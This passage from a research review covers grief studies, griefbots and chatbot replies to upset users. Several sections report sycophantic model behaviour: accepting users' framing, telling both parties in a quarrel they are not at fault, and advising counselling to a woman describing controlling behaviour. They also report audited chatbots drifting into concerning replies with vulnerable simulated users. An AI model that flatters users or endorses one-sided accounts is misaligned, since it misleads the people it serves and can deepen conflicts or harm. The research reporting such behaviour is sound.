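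Wortman and Silver also followed 124 parents who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome. Three weeks after the death, some parents were searching for a reason, thinking of ways they could have prevented it and finding it hard to think about anything else. The more they did this, the more distressed they were 18 months later. This seems to count against the grief work hypothesis, but the researchers could just as well have been measuring rumination. The parents most affected by the death probably also had more to think about from the start.

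The one exception was widows who described their marriages as full of conflict. They showed little distress in the first weeks but had more difficulties than other widows one to four years later. Delayed grief may therefore happen, though it seems rare.

The belief that everyone must suffer after a loss can lead people to misjudge calm mourners. Wortman and Silver describe clinicians who assumed that a calm mourner was denying the loss, was too weak to face it or had never really been attached to the person. Yet the parents who showed little distress were just as likely as the others to remember their babies as beautiful, intelligent and happy. A chatbot that told a calm user to stop bottling up their grief would make the same mistake as those clinicians.

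Later research by George Bonanno and colleagues found similar patterns. According to Coifman and Bonanno (2010), about 15% to 35% of bereaved people have raised symptoms at first and then recover, while 10% to 15% remain distressed. Diminich and Bonanno (2014) describe most of the rest as resilient, with little disruption to their lives. Some of these people may have grieved a lot in private, since symptoms don't show how someone thinks about a death, but they evidently didn't need a long period of visible distress to recover.

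### Does talking about a death speed recovery?

Stroebe and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly in two studies. In the first, 128 widowed people filled in questionnaires 4, 11, 18 and 25 months after their partner's death, reporting how much they had talked about the loss and shown their feelings, as well as symptoms such as depression, anxiety and poor sleep. People who had been more open at one point were no less distressed at the next. People who were more distressed early on did talk more later, so talking a lot may be more a sign of distress than a way to relieve it.

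Over half of those who returned the first questionnaire dropped out before the end, and some of them had been less depressed than the people who stayed. The study also couldn't distinguish people who were coming to terms with the loss from people who kept going over it without making progress, because both might say they had talked about it often.

The second study was an experiment with 119 people whose partners had died four to eight months earlier. Three groups kept a diary for a week, writing for 10 to 30 minutes a day about their feelings, about practical problems since the death, or about both. Two comparison groups wrote nothing. Over the next six months, intrusive thoughts, avoidance and visits to the doctor declined, but no more among those who wrote than among those who didn't. Writing didn't significantly help people whose partners had died unexpectedly, or those who still felt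 a strong need to talk.

With about 24 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a benefit as small as the average one from expressive writing. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because one comparison group consisted of people who had volunteered by contacting the researchers. Still, a large benefit looks unlikely. Stroebe and colleagues point out that most of these people were already recovering, so any benefit from writing would have had to come on top of that recovery. People in other writing experiments often describe things they have told nobody, whereas most widowed people have already talked about the death.

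### Facing the loss and taking a break from it

Margaret Stroebe and Henk Schut, who both worked on these studies, had proposed an alternative to grief work in 1999. In their dual process model, bereaved people face two sources of stress. One is the loss itself, which they confront when they cry over a photograph or think back to the last days in hospital. The other is everything the loss has changed, such as unfamiliar bills or a family holiday that someone else now has to organise.

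In the dual process model of grief, mourners can't attend to the loss and to the changes it brings to daily life at the same time, so they move back and forth between them and sometimes take a break from both. Confronting the loss is part of coping, but so is putting it aside for an evening. Problems are more likely when someone gets stuck, either dwelling on the death all the time or keeping so busy that they never think about it.

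In the funeral example, the user might cry about their mother in the morning and plan the holiday in the afternoon. The sister's texts about potatoes might be her way of attending to ordinary life. A soothing reply such as "Put the phone down" may give the user a useful rest, as long as they can still think about their mother at other times.

The model describes what many mourners do, but it's less clear that alternating makes them recover. In the diary experiment, people who wrote about both their feelings and their practical problems did no better than the other groups. This was a weak test, because people in those groups could still alternate on their own.

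### When grief does not ease

Prolonged grief disorder is a condition in which intense yearning for the dead person persists and makes daily life difficult. People with it may also feel bitter or numb, find it hard to accept the death, or think that life has no purpose. It can be diagnosed only if at least six months have passed since the death, but the trial below included only people bereaved for a year or more.

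Bryant, Kenny and colleagues (2017) estimate in *Treating Prolonged Grief Disorder* that the condition affects about 7% of bereaved people. *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* gives rates of 9.8% after a natural death and 49% after an unnatural or traumatic one, such as a death by accident, suicide or violence.

Richard Bryant's team tested whether these people need to go back over the death. Their trial, first published in 2014, involved 80 patients in Sydney who had been bereaved for nearly four years on average. All had ten weekly group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which they learned to question thoughts such as "it was my fault", manage rumination and set new goals. They also wrote letters to the dead person about what remained unresolved between them.

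Each patient also had four individual sessions, the only part of the treatment that differed between the two groups. Therapists asked 41 patients to relive the death aloud for 40 minutes, starting from the moment they realised the person was dying, and to repeat the exercise at home. The other 39 could talk about whatever they liked with a supportive therapist.

| | Exposure sessions | Supportive sessions |
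|---|---|---|
| Patients at the start | 41 | 39 |
| Assessed six months after treatment | 27 | 29 |
| Still had prolonged grief disorder at six months | 14.8% | 37.9% |
| Assessed after two years | 23 | 18 |

The percentages represent 4 people versus 11, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The symptom scores are stronger evidence because they used data from all 80 patients. By six months, grief had fallen more in the exposure group (*p* = 0.003), and so had depression. After two years, the difference in grief was still large, at 1.15 standard deviations, but the researchers had lost contact with nearly half the patients by then.

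Treatment that included exposure also did better in a trial by Katherine Shear and colleagues of 151 older adults with complicated grief, an earlier name for much the same condition. The medical news site MDedge reported that about 70% improved with this treatment, compared with 32% of those who had interpersonal therapy, which is more often used for depression.

Bryant and colleagues think that reliving the death makes people less afraid of reminders and helps them see the loss differently, much as Foa and Kozak's theory of fear would predict. They also describe an earlier trial that fits this explanation, in which patients did better when exposure came before work on their thoughts than when it came after. This gives some support to not rushing to reframe a loss, though reliving a death with a therapist is very different from a chatbot first acknowledging how someone feels.

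Behavioural activation, which gets people doing worthwhile activities again, also helps. In an online trial that Bryant and colleagues summarise, people with prolonged grief improved more with either exposure or behavioural activation than people on a waiting list did. Three months later, exposure had done more for depression. Some people may therefore recover mainly by returning to ordinary life, which the dual process model allows for.

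Avoidance is most clearly a problem for people who, long after a death, still can't bear reminders of it and can't get on with their lives. A person who still takes a long detour to avoid passing the hospital three years later might be in this position, unlike someone who takes a weekend off from grieving a month after the funeral.

### General assistants and mourners

Research on chatbots and grief mostly describes what chatbots advise or how people feel about using them. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 general models what they would recommend in 19 cases, mostly of mental disorders. They included one case of normal grief, three weeks after a spouse's death, as a control because someone in that position may need no treatment. They collected 1,845 answers about each case, asking as the person concerned, as a relative or as a clinician.

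Across the 19 cases, models tended to give patients and relatives cautious, simplified advice. When a question named a type of treatment, such as medication, they more often suggested options they had rated as poor first choices, usually with conditions attached. A new widow who asks about pills might therefore hear about some she doesn't need. But the audit recorded only recommendations and included no mourners, so it can't show how such advice affects grief.

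A sympathetic question can steer a mourner away from what they need to say, as a sample conversation in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior – and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) suggests. A user writes to Claude Opus 4.5 as a father whose baby son has died. Claude tells him that his grief is real, then asks how he and his partner are coping together. He answers that the question makes him feel he should be talking about how he supports her, when he "just wanted someone to say I lost him too". Claude then tells him that he lost his son too. He thanks it, but thanks at the end of a single test conversation aren't evidence of recovery.

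Grief Coach, a service for bereaved people, uses a chatbot to send supportive text messages. According to the review *Family Bereavement Support Interventions in Specialist Adult Palliative Care*, subscribers liked it, and those who had used it for six months or longer found it somewhat more helpful, but people who didn't find it helpful had probably cancelled by then.

Researchers can measure later grief in digital programmes. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy (iCBT) for Spanish-Speaking Adults with Prolonged Grief Disorder (PGD)* reports a small trial in which 16 people used an online course and 15 had the same treatment by video call, with assessments up to a year later. Symptoms fell considerably in both groups, but half of the online group dropped out, and there was no untreated group to show how many would have improved anyway. The course was also structured therapy,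 unlike a conversation with a general assistant.

### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some chatbots imitate a particular dead person. Researchers call them griefbots, deadbots or generative ghosts. CBS News reported in *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* (2026) that start-ups build them from emails, photos and voice recordings.

In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people to describe a dead relative or friend, then chat for about 20 minutes with each of two versions of a chatbot. One version spoke as the dead person, and the other spoke about them in the third person. A researcher passed the messages to GPT-4 and lightly edited its answers.

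Most participants enjoyed the experience, and many preferred the version that spoke as the dead person. One said it gave her "the closure I needed so bad". Others found it too real. Participants often addressed even the third-person version as "grandma" or "grandpa", so telling users they are only talking to a narrator may not create much distance.

Many also worried about continued use of such a chatbot, usually more for others than for themselves. One woman thought that her brother, who was still asking how the dead person could have done this to him, might become addicted to looking for an explanation and that "no answer would ever be enough". This resembles the search for meaning that went badly for some people in Sbarra's experiment on writing about a separation.

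The researchers interviewed participants straight after the chats and did not measure their grief or follow up later. Fourteen of the 16 had lost the person at least a year earlier, and all had been willing to try such a chatbot. The study is therefore mostly evidence about immediate comfort among people who were not newly bereaved.

For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used deadbots for one month to two years. Seventeen of them used Doubao, a general assistant, so a specialised app isn't necessary. One woman compared the chatbot to a crutch "that can support me for a moment". Another felt guilty because she had once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to an imitation of her grandmother felt like being forgiven, though she knew it wasn't real.

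Some users feared becoming dependent on the chatbot and tried to limit their use of it. Many remembered the dead person in a more idealised way, and some began to confuse events invented in the chats with real memories. An idealised version of a relative who had hurt them might console users, but could also make it harder for them to work out what the relationship had really been like.

Although these users had much longer experience than Manning's participants, each gave only one interview, and Li and Lan didn't measure grief symptoms. The study also required at least a month's use, which excluded people who had tried a deadbot once and found it distressing. Neither study can show whether imitation chatbots help people recover, delay recovery or make no difference.

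Supporters can cite the theory of continuing bonds, which holds that keeping a relationship with the dead is a normal part of mourning. People visit graves, talk to photographs and ask themselves what their mother would have said. Freud's idea of giving up the attachment is hard to reconcile with how well many people live after a death. The patients in Bryant's trial wrote letters to the dead person as part of their therapy, so addressing the dead need not mean denying the death.

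The objection to a chatbot that imitates someone who has died is that, unlike letters and photographs, it replies. When it asks about the user's day, it makes it easier to behave as though the person were still alive. The user can also start a new conversation every evening, and a company that charges for conversations has a reason to keep them going. Since prolonged grief involves yearning and difficulty accepting the death, the people most drawn to such a chatbot may also be the ones it puts most at risk.

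Both views could be right about different people. Someone who uses a chatbot that imitates the dead person to say what they never managed to say at the bedside is facing the loss, at least for a while, but a person who chats with it every night and avoids all reminders of the death is probably postponing their grief. Until someone measures people's grief before and long after they use these chatbots, it would be sensible to discourage people with prolonged grief from relying on them.

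### Comfort in ordinary and prolonged grief

In ordinary grief, comfort can make a bad evening easier, and there is little reason to think it slows recovery. If a chatbot helps a user sleep after crying about their mother, the user hasn't skipped anything that will cause them trouble later. Its replies can also be kinder than those of some human listeners. One of Li and Lan's participants tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather's death, and the friend told her she had to move forward. But talking about a death doesn't seem to speed recovery either, so there is no reason for a chatbot to press a mourner for details.

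In prolonged grief, comfort alone is probably not enough. In Bryant's trial, patients who had supportive sessions often improved, but they also had ten weeks of group therapy, and patients who relived the death did better. The main danger is that a comforting chatbot makes the condition bearable enough for someone to put off effective treatment for years.

A chatbot that hears from someone who has been unable to function for many months since a death could therefore offer comfort and mention therapy designed for grief. It shouldn't try to lead them through memories of the death. In Bryant's trial, trained psychologists worked with the patients, and the researchers had excluded anyone at severe risk of suicide, whom a chatbot can't reliably identify.

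## What do chatbots say to people who are upset?

Researchers have classified thousands of chatbot replies, and nearly all of them contain some comfort. This supports about half of the claim behind the worry about soothing replies, which is that chatbots answer strong feelings with comfort or with advice to keep the peace. The evidence that models habitually tell people to calm down or forgive is weaker than the evidence for a different failing, which is that they tend to accept the user's account of who is to blame.

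### Comfort in almost every reply

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed count of what chatbots say to people who are upset. Earlier work such as BOLT, a 2024 framework for describing how models behave as therapists, found that their replies differed systematically from high-quality therapy. Chi's team extended this work to everyday support. They took 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two for venting and two for advice, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answer each post three times: once with only the post, once with a short instruction to reply as the writer's close friend, and once with a short instruction to reply as the writer's therapist.

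Two other models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then checked each reply for nine behaviours and rated how strong each one was. Both models returned ratings for 8,930 replies. A statistical analysis sorted the behaviours into three groups, which roughly match soothing, reframing and endorsement. The last two columns show how the friend and therapist instructions changed each group's score, in standard deviations, compared with no instruction.

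| Group | Behaviours | Share of replies with each behaviour | As a friend | As a therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Validating the feeling, calming the person, affirming their worth | 80–93% | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframing | Offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology, disagreeing about blame | 68–85% | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorsement | Agreeing about motives or causes, agreeing about blame, intensifying the emotion | 19–40% | +0.21 | −0.10 |

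At least 80% of the replies therefore did something to calm the writer. The soothing reply to the user whose sister missed the funeral includes almost the same line as one of the examples in the rating instructions, "None of this has to get solved tonight".

The gap between validation and endorsement is partly due to how they were defined. A reply counted as validation if it referred to the writer's emotional state at all. To count as endorsement, it had to do more, such as present a guess about someone's motives as fact or agree that someone was at fault.

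The high figures for reframing include replies that support the writer as well as replies that might smooth over a conflict, so they also don't mean that the model kept asking people to see the other side. Telling someone who feels guilty, "You're not selfish for wanting a night off," counted as disagreeing about blame, and so did telling an angry person that a company's policy was fairly standard.

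Comforting replies were about as likely as other replies to agree with the writer's story (the correlation between soothing and endorsement was 0.04).

### Venting and the friendly chatbot

Replies to people who were venting contained more soothing than replies to people asking for advice (by 0.58 standard deviations), but also more endorsement (by 0.31). The difference in endorsement shrank to 0.23 when Chi and colleagues accounted for each post's length, topic, negative emotion and amount of conflict. The two kinds of post came mostly from different people, so other differences between the two groups could still explain some of the difference in endorsement.

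Venting is an awkward time for a model to become more agreeable, because people's accounts are probably at their most one-sided then. In a larger collection of posts by 14,040 people who had used both kinds of community, the same people wrote in more all-or-nothing terms when they vented (*d* = 0.66).

The friend and therapist instructions both made the model more soothing, but the friend instruction also made it agree more and reframe less, while the therapist instruction did the reverse. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to endorse the writer's view of motives or causes, and 7 points more likely to agree about blame. The gap in endorsement was wider when the writer was venting.

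Friend replies were no more likely to intensify emotions, so their agreement was fairly calm. A friendly chatbot could endorse the user's account without calling the sister selfish. For example, it could say gently that she had put her job before her family, which the user believes but the chatbot can't know.

These shifts are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But they came from a two-sentence instruction, and people who want support often ask a chatbot to act as a friend.

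### Agreement that readers miss

Because models rated the replies, Chi and colleagues checked whether people would rate them the same way. Two raters with clinical training, recruited from a university counselling programme, independently assessed 60 replies. They agreed with each other well about soothing (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and fairly well about reframing (0.69), but much less about endorsement (0.40). Each model's ratings agreed substantially with the average of the two people's ratings (0.63 to 0.72).

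The researchers then recruited 94 American adults without this training. Each person read one post with its three replies, and about three people rated each reply. By majority vote, they noticed only 18 of the 30 cases of endorsement that both trained raters had found (60%, with a plausible range of 42% to 75%). They noticed 86% of the soothing.

They also rated the default, friend and therapist replies as almost equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They could often tell which replies came from the therapist version, so they did notice some difference. The helpfulness ratings gave almost no indication of how much a reply agreed with the writer's story.

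Even trained raters found endorsement hard to judge, so some of what the other readers "missed" may have been debatable. Those readers were also looking at someone else's problem. A person who is furious with their own sister might notice agreement even less, or might notice it and like it.

The study covers only the first reply to a post and did not measure what happened to the people who wrote the posts. It can show that a chatbot endorses a grievance, but not that the endorsement makes the grievance last longer. The model that rated the replies may also overlook the same problems as the model that wrote them.

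### Do models agree more than people do?

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine learning conference ICLR, compared 11 models with people and broadened the usual idea of sycophancy. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's concept of face, the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A reply can protect a user's face by affirming them or by avoiding anything that might challenge them. The paper calls too much of either "social sycophancy".

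In 3,027 requests for general advice, the models protected face far more often than people did.

| What the reply did | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the user | 72% | 22% |
| Avoided giving direct guidance | 84% | 21% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 88% | 60% |

Validation is the least worrying of these. The experiments with human listeners gave little reason to think that acknowledging a feeling does harm, so counting it as sycophancy may make models look worse than they are. Accepting the framing means answering a question as asked, even when it rests on a doubtful assumption, which is closer to endorsement. On 3,777 statements chosen because they contained such assumptions, like "I think my partner doesn't care about me", the models failed to challenge the assumption 86% of the time.

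The most informative test used a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose writers the forum had judged not to be in the wrong and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's side. They then asked each model for a verdict on both versions. In 48% of cases, the models told both people that they were not in the wrong.

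A chatbot gets only one version of events, and people rarely describe their own behaviour harshly. A person who heard only that version might sometimes be misled too. If the sister typed her own account of the funeral, perhaps about a deadline and a fear of losing her job, the same model might well support her.

These models were mostly older than GPT-5.6, which may partly explain why Chi and colleagues found so much more reframing. The studies also use different definitions, so the same reply can count as reframing in one because it tells a user that they did nothing wrong, and as sycophancy in the other because it accepts everything the user said about the other person.

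### Sympathy to a template

Comforting replies also tend to follow the same pattern. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, divided supportive replies into ten moves, such as paraphrasing, validating, giving advice and asking questions. The typical model reply first repeats what the person said and tells them the feeling makes sense, then alternates between advice or information and further encouragement.

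In the first study, this pattern fitted 83% to 90% of replies from three models and 40% of replies by paid human writers. In a second set of replies, which the researchers had not used to find the pattern, it fitted 60% to 83% of model replies but only 6% of popular Reddit comments. The pattern is fairly loose, since it allows seven of the ten moves and lets many of them repeat. It leaves out talking about one's own experience, which probably explains part of the difference, since 68% of the Reddit comments did this and models in the first study never did.

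One of the sample replies answers someone whose rage at a video game had led to self-harm. It says it is understandable to feel passionate about the game, then lists six strategies, including breathing exercises and seeking professional help. It also recommends jumping jacks or push-ups to "release pent-up energy". The evidence on anger gives at least modest support to breathing exercises, but it does not support the idea that exertion releases anger.

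The reply includes no question about what happens just before the rage starts. In the first study, only 1% to 11% of replies contained a question, depending on the model. Without questions, a model has to infer the missing details, usually from what the user has already said.

Even in longer conversations, chatbots asked questions less often than people did. *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 322 supportive conversations with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Depending on the model, 25% to 34% of replies included a question, compared with 42% in a set of conversations between people. When a model used a conversational move, it repeated that move in its next reply 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters.

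All these models are old now, and the human conversations were about different problems. But the repetition suggests how comfort could become unhelpful. A user who has heard three times that their anger at their sister makes sense may need someone to ask what they want from her.

### Advice to keep the peace

No direct count of how often models tell people to calm down, compromise or forgive has turned up. Two studies come close.

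van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, gave 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice to four low-cost models and compared their answers with the most popular comments. On a scale based on words about leaving or staying, the comments scored 0.58 and the models between 0.20 and 0.40. The gap was widest for 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, typically because of abuse, infidelity or a threat to someone's safety. There the comments scored 0.87 and the models 0.34 to 0.57.

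In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. The top commenter called this controlling behaviour and told her to start planning to leave. GPT-4.1-nano validated her frustration, then suggested a conversation about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. That advice treats control as a communication problem, which could be dangerous if he reacts badly to being challenged.

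The models also asked people to understand their partner's perspective much more often than commenters did. GPT-4.1-nano did so at 10 times the commenters' rate, and Ministral, the most extreme of the four models, at 32 times. But commenters used such phrases only about 0.01 times per 1,000 characters, so even Ministral used roughly one every 3,000 characters, or several hundred words. The word lists will have missed subtler versions of this advice, but the models do not seem to have constantly pressed people to see the other side.

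Reddit is also an extreme standard for comparison. Its voting system rewards blunt verdicts, and van Nuenen doesn't treat the comments as correct. Commenters who tell someone to leave a partner don't have to consider practical consequences, such as who will pay the rent. The comparisons in *ELEPHANT* have the same problem because they also relied on replies from strangers. A user's friends would probably be more validating than Reddit and less quick to recommend a breakup.

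In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.5, to choose a course of action for 600 everyday problems with family, friends, partners and colleagues. When the questions were in English, the models chose "redirection" 52.0% of the time, "confrontation" 34.1% of the time and withdrawal 13.9% of the time. "Confrontation" could mean just raising the issue with the other person.

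Redirection includes compromise and mediation, but also reframing the problem or switching from a text to a phone call. The models therefore chose compromise at most 52% of the time, and possibly much less. When they read and answered the questions in 12 other languages, redirection rose to 57.6% and confrontation fell to 28.8%. Users who don't write in English may get slightly more conciliatory advice, though the models had to choose between three options, which isn't the same as writing an ordinary reply.

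Mild advice can also rest on an unstated guess about what happened. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), 63 of 72 replies to ambiguous social situations recommended an action that made sense under only one interpretation of events. One user wondered whether a friend had forgotten a debt or was avoiding it. Google's Gemini recommended "a direct, but gentle, conversation", as if the problem were an awkward misunderstanding. A chatbot that gave the same advice to the user in the funeral example would be assuming that the sister meant no harm.

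Chatbots also sometimes give noncommittal replies. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) introduces a test that counts such replies as failures. In one item, a parent who has fought with their partner every day for six months asks whether to try couples therapy or separate. A model fails if it offers general support, or says that only the parent can decide, without helping them compare the two options.

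Models don't always calm a conflict, either. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (2026) describes escalation as a neglected failing of models in tense conversations. Guidance based on Nonviolent Communication, a method for discussing conflict without blame, reduced escalation in three models. Other models simulated the users, so it's unclear how often real quarrels would go the same way.

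### Ten turns with a vulnerable user

A reply that is harmless once may be harmful when repeated ten times. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) describes an audit called SIM-VAIL, designed to study this problem. VAIL stands for "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loops", in which supportive replies gradually strengthen the thinking that keeps someone unwell.

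Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed, being reassured or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots. Another model scored the 810 conversations for 13 kinds of risk on a scale from 1 to 10.

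Scores for concerning behaviour rose as the conversations went on. They were highest when the simulated user had psychosis or mania, and when the user romanticised their condition, wanted to depend on the chatbot or sought help with something risky. They were in the middle when the user wanted a belief confirmed, and lowest when the user wanted reassurance or quick relief from distress.

The last result is some evidence against the worry about soothing, since requests for comfort were the least troubling kind. But reassurance can cause harm slowly. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may seek it repeatedly, and a ten-turn conversation can't show the effects over months. When risks did appear with users who had depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment, they also tended more towards dependence and avoidance than open encouragement of harm.

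The chatbots differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. Claude had also played the user, so the researchers repeated its test with GPT-5 as both user and judge. Claude's score rose to 1.9, which was still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

In 482 conversations, Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversations, so one concerning reply seems to make later ones more likely.

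To check the scoring, 27 doctors rated a sample of the exchanges. Their ratings correlated only moderately with the model's (0.49), but two doctors rating the same exchange agreed slightly less (0.41). A more important limit is that the simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so the audit shows how chatbots can go wrong with vulnerable people but not how often they do in ordinary use.

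### Hushing the feeling or agreeing with the story

Chatbots seem more likely to fail by agreeing with the user's story than by encouraging the user to suppress feelings. Few replies steer the user away from a feeling, and most name it and say that it makes sense. Even the model that most often openly urged users to see their partner's side did so rarely. By contrast, the models in *ELEPHANT* accepted the user's framing in 88% of replies to general questions and often told both sides of the same quarrel that they were not at fault.

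The comparison is rough, because nobody has counted both failings in the same set of replies. Chatbots may also be agreeing less often. GPT-5.6 gave each kind of endorsement in only a minority of its replies.

A chatbot can also show both failings at once. It could agree that the sister behaved selfishly and then suggest a gentle chat after the holiday. The user would be more convinced that the sister had wronged them, but no closer to telling her so.

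Training on people's preferences could produce both habits. Developers ask people which of two replies to the same message is better, then adjust the model to write more like the preferred replies. Cheng and colleagues found that collections of these choices reward social sycophancy. This is the most direct evidence on the question, though it doesn't show how much of any particular model's behaviour comes from this training.

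Comforting replies have an advantage when someone chooses between two replies, because relief comes at once and recovery comes later, if at all. In Nils and Rimé's film experiment, viewers felt closer to friends who comforted them, but the comfort didn't make the film less upsetting two days later. A rater who chooses within a minute of reading can favor a reply for the closeness it creates without knowing whether it would help days later. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that people rate model replies as more empathic than human ones because models have learned a template that people like.

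Training can reward agreement in the same way when the user is angry, because people like being told they are right. The American raters in Chi's study didn't clearly prefer the more agreeable friend replies, which suggests that agreement could also persist for another reason. If raters often fail to notice endorsement, they can't mark it down, and training is unlikely to remove it.

Whether a model comforts users or sides with them may therefore depend mostly on what they write. A model that has learned to please people would comfort someone who is crying about their mother and side with someone who is furious at their sister. The user in the funeral example is both, so they could easily get both replies at once.

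Preference training is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Van Nuenen suggests that safety training may make models reluctant to recommend drastic steps, and that learning from many kinds of text may average out strong advice. The models could be blunter when instructed. On 500 of the prompts, with instructions to answer like a commenter on the forum, the gap in advice to leave shrank by 38%.

Developers could also encourage soothing through the tests they use. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories*, by Tan, Xiong and colleagues, scores models partly by a simulated user's average mood over a conversation, on the principle that good support leads people towards a positive mood or keeps them there. A developer who trained a model to score well on this test would have a reason to make it cheer users up quickly. A question that led the user from anger at their sister to grief for their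 mother would probably lower the score, even if it was the question the user most needed.

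## Do people feel better after one conversation, and does it last?

People usually feel better just after telling a chatbot about something upsetting. In several experiments, their anger or stress fell within minutes. Researchers mostly don't know whether the improvement lasts, because they nearly always question people as soon as the conversation ends. The best evidence of harm concerns chatbots that take the user's side in a quarrel, which makes people surer they are right and less willing to repair the relationship.

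### Venting to a chatbot

Hu, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *AI as your ally*, asked 150 students in Singapore to vent about a recent frustrating experience with another person. They did this twice, a week apart, once by typing in a Word document and once by chatting with My AI, the assistant in the messaging app Snapchat. Each session lasted ten minutes, and the researchers varied the order.

Students reported less anger, frustration and fear after using the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but they felt no less lonely and no better supported. Sadness and stress didn't differ significantly either, according to *When No One's Around to Listen*, an account from Singapore Management University, where Hu was a doctoral student. A chatbot might do more for the user's anger at their sister than for their grief. That is only a guess, because the students had chosen frustrating events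 and may not have felt very sad to begin with.

The students answered the questions only after each session, so the experiment can't show whether the chatbot reduced their anger or the journal increased it, since expressive writing can worsen people's mood at first. Ten minutes of writing is still a fairer comparison than the very short journal entries in Heffner's study.

Hu told Dolan (2024), in *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests*, that the study was too short to show whether the benefits last. But the students came back a week later, and asking them then how much the first event still bothered them would have been a simple test of recovery.

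Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, tested whether venting works because people think someone is listening. They randomly assigned 279 people to vent either to a chatbot or to what seemed to be a person. A chatbot wrote all the replies, but the researchers lightly edited the "human" ones to make them more believable. The two groups had similar drops in stress and loneliness and similar gains in perceived support.

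This may not contradict the earlier finding on loneliness, because the two experiments made different comparisons. The earlier one compared a chatbot with a journal, and people might feel a little less lonely after using either. The later one compared people before and after venting. It had no group that didn't vent, so some of the improvement could have come from time passing.

In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), people's average rating of how stressful a situation was fell from 3.38 to 3.09 after a chatbot helped them reappraise it. The drop is small, and because this study also had no comparison group, it's hard to say how much of it the chatbot caused.

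### Chatbots against human supporters

Chatbots can score far higher than people when researchers compare written replies. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), people read replies that language models, human experts or human non-experts had written in response to verbal harassment. They felt much more able to cope after reading the models' replies (average rating 5.45) than after reading the experts' (3.83) or non-experts' (3.96). The models' average was more than one standard deviation above the experts'.

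Results from live conversations are less impressive. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) ran six studies with 3,341 people on support after minor slights. They expected AI to have an advantage because people assume it can't feel much and so won't judge them. In a pilot study, people rated humans' capacity to judge others negatively at 6.20 out of 7 and AI's at 3.76.

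In the first experiment, 600 people imagined working in a university bookshop and arriving late because of a traffic jam. They heard a recording of a supervisor being rude to them, wrote a message about it and listened to a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same supportive message, but some thought it came from a coworker and others from an AI system. Those who thought it came from AI were less afraid of being judged (3.00 against 3.45 on a five-point scale), less anxious (3.19 against 3.73) and less stressed (2.97 against 3.39). The results were much the same in an experiment with 1,099 people, whether the supposed human was a coworker or a stranger on a support hotline.

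The advantage disappeared when real people wrote the replies. In one study, 448 people described a bad encounter, such as rudeness in a restaurant or a dispute with a neighbour, and received a single message from either GPT-3.5 or another person. People were again less afraid of being judged by the AI (1.39 against 1.74), but negative emotion, anxiety and stress did not differ significantly between the two groups. Raveendhran and Foulk emphasise that people who feared judgement less also tended to feel better. That may help to explain how support works, but the two groups still ended up about equally upset.

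The result was similar in a study of longer exchanges, where 401 people had a back-and-forth conversation with either GPT-4o or a person and rated the support as about equally effective. The human supporters in both studies were strangers recruited online, who are probably less helpful than close friends and perhaps than trained listeners.

The experiments may also miss the effect of choice, since real users decide for themselves to open a chatbot. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) asked people to describe an emotional experience from the past month and say whether they would rather discuss it with AI or a person. They then had a short text conversation, and AI support was better only for those who had chosen it. Averages from experiments that assign people to a chatbot may therefore understate the relief of those who want one, and be a poor guide to how a reluctant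 user would feel.

### What an AI label changes

In the bookshop experiments, people felt better when they thought the support came from AI. Li and Shih found the opposite in *Managing Anger*. They asked 1,208 US employees to write at least 80 words about something at work that had made them angry, then discuss it in at least five exchanges with an "expert in emotion regulation". GPT-4o wrote all the replies. Some employees knew they were talking to a chatbot, while others thought they were talking to Emily Carter, a consultant with an invented LinkedIn profile.

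In every conversation, the chatbot tried to help the employee reappraise the event. In half of the conditions, it also validated their feelings. The employees rated their anger from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation, then rated how well it had helped them manage their anger.

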